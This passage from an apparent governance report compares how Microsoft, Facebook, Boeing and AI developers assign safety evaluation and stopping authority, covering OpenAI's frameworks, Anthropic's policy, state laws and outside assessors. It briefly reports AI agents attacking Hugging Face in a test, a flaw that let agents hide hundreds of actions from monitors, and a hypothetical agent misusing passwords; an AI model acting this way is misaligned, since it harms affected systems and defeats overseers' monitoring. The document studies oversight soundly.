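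In September 2014 Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group, which by then ran this work. It laid off an undisclosed number of the group's staff as part of a much larger round of job cuts. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that the rest would be split between the Cloud and Enterprise division and the legal department. Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the change in Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014) and said he had designed it. He argued that processes built for boxed software that shipped every three years no longer suited online services that changed constantly. He also said that moving into the engineering division would let his staff influence decisions sooner, and that they would keep company-wide responsibility for the SDL.

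Christopher Budd, who had spent about a decade in Microsoft's security response centre, made much the same case to Lemos (2014), in *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*. He said that security staff who work inside the business from the beginning don't have to frustrate designers with late requests for changes. He also thought that most of Microsoft's improvements had come before it created the separate group in 2008. When he spoke to Lemos, Budd worked for a security firm outside Microsoft, so he had less reason than Charney to defend the decision.

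In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. Signing keys are used to prove that logins are genuine, so anyone who holds one can forge logins. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. GeekWire reported that the board thought the company had "drifted away" from the ethos of Gates's 2002 message.

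The evidence for blaming the 2014 reorganisation is weak. Nine years separate the two events, and the reorganisation isn't among the seven reasons the board gave for its conclusion. However, the board did criticise a decision Microsoft made in 2021 about its signing keys. Microsoft had been replacing them by hand, but stopped completely after a large cloud outage, without having finished an automatic system to take over. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have been retired in March 2021. An outage is obvious within minutes, while an old key can go two years without causing visible trouble. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people will neglect work that is harder to measure, which seems to have happened here.

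Microsoft responded by giving its security staff more direct access to senior leaders. In *Security above all else*, Bell (2024) announced that new deputy chief information security officers would work with engineering teams and report progress directly to these leaders, who would review it weekly. The board would review it quarterly, and part of senior executives' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* reported that some of these officers covered particular engineering divisions. Security specialists therefore kept working closely with engineers but no longer depended on a single division to pass on their concerns. Bell's announcement did not give the deputies the right to stop a release.

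### Facebook: integrity beside growth

At Facebook, Javier Olivan led both growth and the integrity teams, which dealt with problems such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the civic integrity team, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and to American regulators. She later testified to the Senate.

The documents show that the integrity staff knew the product well and were willing to report bad news. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which rewarded comments and reshares. Its researchers found that this favoured angry and divisive posts. They proposed giving less weight to the prediction that a post would set off a long chain of reshares, and Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. But according to an internal memo from April 2020, quoted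 by the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend the change if it materially reduced the interactions measure.

If the memo is accurate, the process failed mostly at the final decision. The researchers had found the problem and told Zuckerberg, who could act on it. But Facebook hadn't agreed in advance on how much divisive content was too much, so he had to weigh a harm that was hard to count against a measure that the company tracked closely. Letting the integrity teams report to him separately wouldn't have changed that, because he had already heard about the problem.

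Zuckerberg said the disclosures gave a false picture of the company, and asked why a firm that didn't care about harmful content would employ so many people to fight it. Facebook said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that it had spent $13 billion in those areas since 2016. Haugen and others said Facebook had disbanded its civic integrity team in December 2020, and Haugen thought the company was abandoning the work. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity teams, said Facebook had instead merged the team into a larger central one so that other parts of the company could use its methods. Even if Rosen was right, the merger could have left nobody with elections as their main responsibility.

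The two sides disagreed about how to measure success. According to internal documents, Facebook took action against only an estimated 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform. Rosen answered that what mattered was how often people saw hate speech, which was about five views in every 10,000, roughly half the rate of three quarters earlier. Both figures could be right, because Facebook can make a post less visible without removing it. Integrity teams can change the ranking system in this way much more easily when they work closely with the people who build it. Neither source is a very good guide to how the arrangement worked day to day, because Haugen's documents are a selection and Facebook's figures come from the company itself.

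### Boeing: employees who acted for the regulator

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has authorised some manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing chose and supervised its own. It had about 1,500, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

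The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The most detailed inquiry is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff found failures at both Boeing and the FAA that had "played instrumental and causative roles" in the crashes, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", Airline Weekly reported in *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

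In several cases the information existed but never reached the regulator. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the FAA did not learn of it. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities also reported signs of such pressure in 2019.

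The FAA could have grounded the plane, but it also hesitated. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, and after many other countries had already done so.

Delegation may still be a good idea. American air travel became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and Boeing's engineers knew far more about their planes than a small government office could. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the certification system, including delegation, was effective. Congress kept delegation but changed the rules for the employees who do the checking. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which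 became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, gives those employees FAA advisers to talk to, and prohibits managers from interfering with them. It also limits what the FAA can delegate on new and critical design features before the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

These changes addressed the right weakness, but the employees still worked for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's new structure reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

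### What a stopping rule depends on

The arrangements differ in whether anyone set a stopping rule in advance, whether the checkers had their own reporting line to top management, and whether the harm was easy to see and undo.

| Firm and harm | Stopping rule fixed beforehand | Checkers' own line to the top | How soon harm shows | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs, faulty equipment | Yes, a number of faults per sample | Yes, a separate department | Often at inspection | Usually, by repair |
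| Google, outages | Yes, though a team can loosen it | Yes, separate managers | Within minutes | Mostly |
| Microsoft, insecure software | Partly; the review had to happen, but executives could settle disputes | Yes at first, through a division after 2014, direct again from 2024 | Sometimes after years | It can fix the flaw but not recover stolen data |
| Facebook, harmful posts | No | No, through the head of growth | People disagree about how to measure it | Only partly |
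| Boeing, crashes | Yes, legal safety standards | In law, though Boeing managers supervised them | Possibly only in a crash | No |

Five cases can't show which of these features matters most, especially as they tend to occur together. But a fixed rule and a powerful outside authority are probably not enough. Boeing had both, and they failed partly because the facts that should have triggered the rule stayed inside the company. Google's error budget avoids that problem because a machine counts the failures. It probably works well because outages are easy to count, and copying the rule without the measurement would achieve much less.

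Some AI companies' products resemble Google's services, and an error budget would suit a chatbot that is sometimes slow or unavailable. Dangerous behaviour is closer to the MCAS problem, since the company needs to know about it before release. For that, the company could set a rule for test results in advance. Suppose it had decided that Kestrel couldn't ship unless tests showed, with 95% confidence, that it misused passwords in fewer than one run in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 runs without misuse, because $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. The embedded evaluator's 50 runs would have been far too few for the head of the team to call the issue fixed. But the rule would work only if somebody had thought to put passwords on the test machine, and if the head of the team couldn't relax the threshold himself as the launch date approached.

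## What company rules and laws say about who evaluates and who decides

A threshold for Kestrel's test results would do little good if the head of the product team could relax it a week before launch. Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks that partly address this problem, and some governments now have laws about those frameworks. The frameworks and laws are good evidence of who has formal authority, but poor evidence of how people use it. For example, a chief executive can ignore a committee with detailed written duties, or always defer to an adviser whom no document mentions.

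### Twelve policies compared

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, covers the twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. All twelve included some provision for accountability. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft set both kinds of conditions, while xAI set them only for deployment. xAI was also the only one of these six with no timetable for evaluations and no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

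Somebody still has to judge whether a model meets a condition for halting. Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, left the final decision on a high-risk model to executive officers or their delegates. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, left it to an unspecified corporate governance body. Amazon gave part of the work to the builders, writing that once a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". Amazon's wording still allows somebody else to check those safeguards, unlike the Kestrel example, in which the engineer who built the safeguards also judged whether they worked.

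### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, step by step

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) applies to three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model with High capability could automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model with Critical capability could, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them.

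The process starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different functions, reviews and approves these threat models. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. The framework covers new frontier models, significant agents that only OpenAI staff use, and existing models that gain significant new features.

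OpenAI then runs automated tests, with thresholds set in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. A high score doesn't decide the outcome by itself, because SAG also weighs other evidence, including how reliable the test was. The rule is therefore less strict than Google's error budget, which stops releases when there are too many failures.

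A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and how well those protections work. SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while dealing with the risk.

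SAG is responsible for the assessment, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI specifies that leadership can decide without SAG's participation, so SAG cannot "filibuster" a release by delaying its recommendation. The chief executive is accountable to the board, which can reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also review decisions and demand information.

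Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Under these rules, leadership could decline to reappoint a member who often recommended delay, though the rules don't show whether this has ever happened.

The framework doesn't specify who runs the tests. OpenAI writes that "our team" develops or adopts the evaluations, which could mean a separate safety department or the people who trained the model. The rules also don't prevent the head of research or of a product from sitting on SAG. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, describes the group as "internal safety leaders", but the framework itself refers only to "OpenAI leaders".

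OpenAI's framework is stricter about computer security. It calls for "separation of duties" in access to systems and data, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits. It has no equivalent rule for model testing, so the people who build a model could also design its tests, run them and write the report that SAG reads without breaking the framework.

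Employees can request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. This gives them some ways to ask questions, but they can't impose consequences on leadership, which accountability also requires.

The framework probably wouldn't have caught Kestrel's flaw either. The overnight feature might count as a significant change, but misusing passwords in one run out of a hundred is far less harmful than causing thousands of deaths. OpenAI handles lesser harms under other safety rules, which the framework doesn't set out.

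### A second framework, written for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. One of the campaign's complaints is that the new document drops SAG's assigned duties. In the table below, "blank" means the document names nobody for the step.

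| Step | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving threat models | SAG | Blank |
| Running the tests | Blank | Blank |
| Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold | SAG | Blank |
| Judging whether the safeguards are adequate | SAG | Blank, though SAG's recommendations inform the written justification |
| Making the final decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Blank, with a reference to the older framework |
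| Overseeing or overruling | The SSC reviews; the board may reverse | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees, for EU purposes |
| Internal deployment | Covered for significant agents; stricter rules for some dangerous capabilities | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The critics are right about the assigned duties, but the newer document still refers to SAG's recommendations and cites the older framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) also wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. SAG presumably still does the same work. The practical difference is legal, because OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under SB 53, which makes the promises in it the easiest for California to enforce.

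The newer document is broader in some ways. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the older threshold. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The older promise about outside testing was not very strong, because OpenAI committed to using third parties only if it thought a model warranted deeper testing and suitable testers were available. Under the newer document, OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

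The critics have a stronger point about halting development. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer document describes almost the same level of cyber capability but doesn't explicitly require a halt. It also makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for legal compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. Regulators would therefore know which company to fine, but an investigator would still have to work out who made the decision.

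### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had decided to treat as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If that is true, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before.

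The argument is over a few words in a table where OpenAI lists the safeguards it requires for models with High cyber capability. These include protections against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) for "large-scale internal deployment". The list makes no exception for particular kinds of model. The neighbouring column describes the risk that such a model could evade OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

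OpenAI replied that the protections were needed only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The critics' reading fits the text better, because the condition appears in the description of the risk and not in the list of safeguards. OpenAI's reading still makes some sense. If the protections exist to stop a danger that requires two abilities, a model with only one may not need them. Both sides can cite another table in the framework, which calls for a safeguards report on misalignment whenever a model has High capability in any tracked area, but lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

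Even under OpenAI's interpretation of the rule, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to need the protections. According to Nolan, the company relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including SAG, and admitted that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the results. SAG may have been right about the model, but it is a weak check on how OpenAI's leadership interprets the company's rules, because that leadership appoints its members.

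California's attorney general could provide an outside check, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A similar complaint would probably be harder to bring now, because the Frontier Governance Framework has no specific rule linking High cyber capability to protections against misalignment inside the company. But SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the older framework while ignoring that framework's rules.

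### The promised rewrite and the November safeguards

The next model was a harder test of the framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability.

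The Preparedness Framework had no ready standard for such a model. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that the company restarted the paused run on 28 August without having updated it, and calls the safeguards for Astra improvised. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its rule about halting development. The rule applies until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and doesn't require it to put them in the framework. By then OpenAI had slowed its training and was describing stronger protections. But a company loses much of the advantage of deciding in advance if it writes rules for a particular model when it already wants to train and release it.

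OpenAI seems not to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early November. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for its new practices. The posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a revised Model Spec, the company's guide to how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could have posted a new version elsewhere.

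The September post did propose a change in how the company decides to train models. OpenAI argued that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation, ideally a "safety case", which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. Under ordinary testing, an evaluator has to find a problem to stop the work. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, who must first show why it is safe, so a missing test counts against them.

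On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the company's safeguards into three stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train in environments without internet access, and monitoring automatically stops the work if a model gets past that restriction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once staff start using a model internally, it may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. In external deployment, the safeguards also have to address misuse by customers.

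IT之家 also describes Control Room, a system that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to add their own off switch. That is sensible in a company with merged roles, because a team in a hurry can't forget to include the control. But the 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody gives the instruction, which could be far longer if an engineer first has to persuade a research lead that a warning is serious.

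### What two attorneys general gave the SSC

The SSC's powers have grown since OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework. In October 2025 the company finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.

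On paper, this gives the SSC the power to decide, which SAG lacks. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee has formally used this power to request delays. The Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, still describes only a power to review decisions and a board that may reverse them.

The committee's independence has limits. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI hadn't named one yet. A director who serves on both boards may have to delay a model to protect the mission and then deal with the lost revenue as a director of the company. The concession about the mission addresses this conflict in law, but it can't remove the financial pressure on the director.

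Access to information may matter more. The SSC's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee would rely on what managers choose to tell it. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's rights, so it is unclear which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions and whether, for example, an early decision to let agents run unattended in a test would require the committee's approval.

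### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gave formal power to a single person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, handled reports that staff had broken the policy, and told the board about serious violations. The officer and the chief executive together made the final judgment on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, before going ahead.

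This officer was in a stronger position than SAG because the policy required the officer's agreement, not just advice. Naming one person also eased the problem of many hands, since an investigator would know whom to question. But that person isn't necessarily independent. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He presumably understood the models very well, but he also had a large stake in the research that produced them. The post therefore gave Anthropic a clear decision-maker but not a separate safety function at the top.

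Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, changed the rules that the officer enforces. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The officer therefore has a weaker written basis for insisting that work on a model stop, whatever formal powers the post has.

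### What the law requires companies to assign

The EU's code of practice has the most specific rules about roles. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One commitment covers responsibility for systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories must assign oversight of this risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and day-to-day ownership to executives and managers. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor the company's work on risk. That executive can't also be responsible for the core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research or product development.

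This comes close to requiring a separate safety function at executive level. A chief science officer who runs research couldn't hold the monitoring post, but the company could appoint someone else to it. The code still lets companies put evaluators on product teams. It would fit the arrangement suggested for Kestrel, in which the evaluator works with the builders but a separate executive reviews her results.

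OpenAI names the board of OpenAI Ireland as the body that oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but doesn't name an executive for the monitoring role. The full framework that OpenAI maintains under the code may name one, but the public can't check because the published document is only a summary.

California's SB 53 leaves much more to the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the law as requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its internal governance, but the law doesn't specify who must evaluate a model or who may stop it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law to Nolan as requiring a company to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

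That flexibility gives cautious lawyers a reason to have their companies promise less, because the penalty is for broken promises. A company that gives a named officer a veto can break the law by ignoring it, a risk that is much smaller if the company promises only "appropriate" governance. Lawmakers might still reasonably prefer this to prescribing an organisational structure when nobody knows which one works best.

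New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies largely on companies' own published frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An audit could reveal that a company had skipped a test or bypassed its safety committee, but the results from Gujarat suggest that an audit's reliability depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. Neither approach gives the person who finds a dangerous flaw the right to delay a release.

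President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press and other outlets described it as a voluntary promise by the companies to police themselves. If a company appointed a committee and then ignored it, nobody could take the company to court for breaking the accord.

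States can also sue AI companies under older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The suit names both the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It could therefore test whether the nonprofit must answer for decisions that its committee had the power to stop. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI told reporters that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

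California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, the total for two defendants would be at most about $400,000. Courts may count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants binding orders to change how the company works. Those orders could force OpenAI to reassign roles, which SB 53 doesn't do.

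### Outside assessors inside the company

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access to its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that his company would do the same. In principle, such an evaluator could work close enough to the builders to hear about a feature built overnight, without any of them writing her performance review. Earlier sections found these two advantages hard to combine.

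OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this.

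The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find things a company's own staff have missed. The reporting was less encouraging, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a larger programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

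- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
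- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of alignment.

Transluce's task of looking for missing tests is the most relevant to the problem of a test machine with no passwords on it, because it addresses the earlier choice of which risks to examine. Rerunning OpenAI's tests would show whether the company had reported the results accurately.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that is 24 person-months, compared with about one and a half in the summer pilot. The publication terms are also better. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it's unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

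A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then at least know that a gap existed, which they couldn't have learned from the pilot's summary.

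Outside assessors can have trouble hearing from engineers at all. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. The NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) describes this and other limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

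OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. A company also has legitimate reasons to control access, since assessors could carry secrets to a rival. But an employee who fears her manager's reaction is unlikely to approach an assessor who must first tell the company about her. Boeing's authorised employees knew about a test pilot's alarming result that the regulator hadn't heard about, and approved contacts and formal statements might not have revealed it.

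thezvi judges that the arrangement plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, while still being a good thing for a company to do when nobody was forcing it. That seems fair, given how much more the assessors can see than an outsider who tests a finished model. OpenAI also chose the assessors itself, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules, although these organisations' reputations depend on finding problems.

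If Apollo concluded that a model was secretly working against its developers, OpenAI's leadership would still decide whether to release it, and the SSC could block the release. Apollo's main power would be to publish its findings, on terms agreed with OpenAI.

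## Reorganisations of safety teams at AI companies

OpenAI's leadership decides where its safety staff sit in the organisation as well as which models it releases. Between May 2024 and July 2026 it made four well-documented changes to its safety teams, and outsiders can compare the arrangements before and after each one.

| Date | Team | Its work | What happened to the work and staff | What happened to its leaders |
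|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Controlling future AI systems more capable than people | Moved into wider research | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence | Split between the chief economist and other teams | Miles Brundage left |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values | Moved to other roles | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July |
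| July 2026 | All safety teams | Evaluations, safeguards and related research | Stayed, but now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke left |

In late 2023 OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) in The Verge. OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power but dissolved the team within a year of announcing it and folded it into broader research (Fortune, 2024). When Brundage resigned, he said OpenAI's chief economist would take over part of his team's work, but he didn't specify where the other staff would go (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had disbanded its mission alignment team, and Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the members already had other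 roles.

The closed teams did different jobs, although people often count the closures as a single pattern. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that the safety systems team handled guardrails and evaluations, that Preparedness handled the framework, and that other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research. OpenAI may have lost a good deal of long-term research when it closed Superalignment. That closure did not move the people who tested models before release, whereas the July 2026 change did affect them.

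### The July 2026 merger

Wired first reported the reorganisation in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), which quoted a memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Heidecke, who had held the post since 2024.

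Nobody seems to have reported whom Heidecke answered to before the change, so it is unclear how much the merger changed. If he answered to Chen, safety was already part of research, and the merger mainly put another manager between the head of safety and the head of research. If he answered to someone outside research, OpenAI gave up a separate safety function. There is some evidence for the first possibility. The technology site TNW wrote in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. TNW also called Glaese's title new, but Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, had held the same title in 2024.

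Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions." He told staff that safety work was harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them much more often. A final safety check does become harder to fit in as releases speed up. A two-week check takes up about 8% of a six-month release cycle but a third of a six-week one. Evaluators who start earlier can do much of their work while training continues. OpenAI could also have hired more evaluators or released models less often.

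According to TNW's summary, critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. This doesn't really contradict Chen, who was mostly describing how safety staff would learn about problems and influence plans, while the critics were describing what happens when that influence fails. A "role in shaping" a launch also doesn't include the right to decide whether it goes ahead. If Jain wants to stop a model that Glaese's researchers have spent months on, she has to persuade Glaese, who is responsible for both the model and its safety. Glaese's background in alignment may make her easier to persuade than another research leader, but OpenAI could later give the job to someone with different priorities.

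### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Verge's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, OpenAI divided the team's responsibilities among existing teams by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity.

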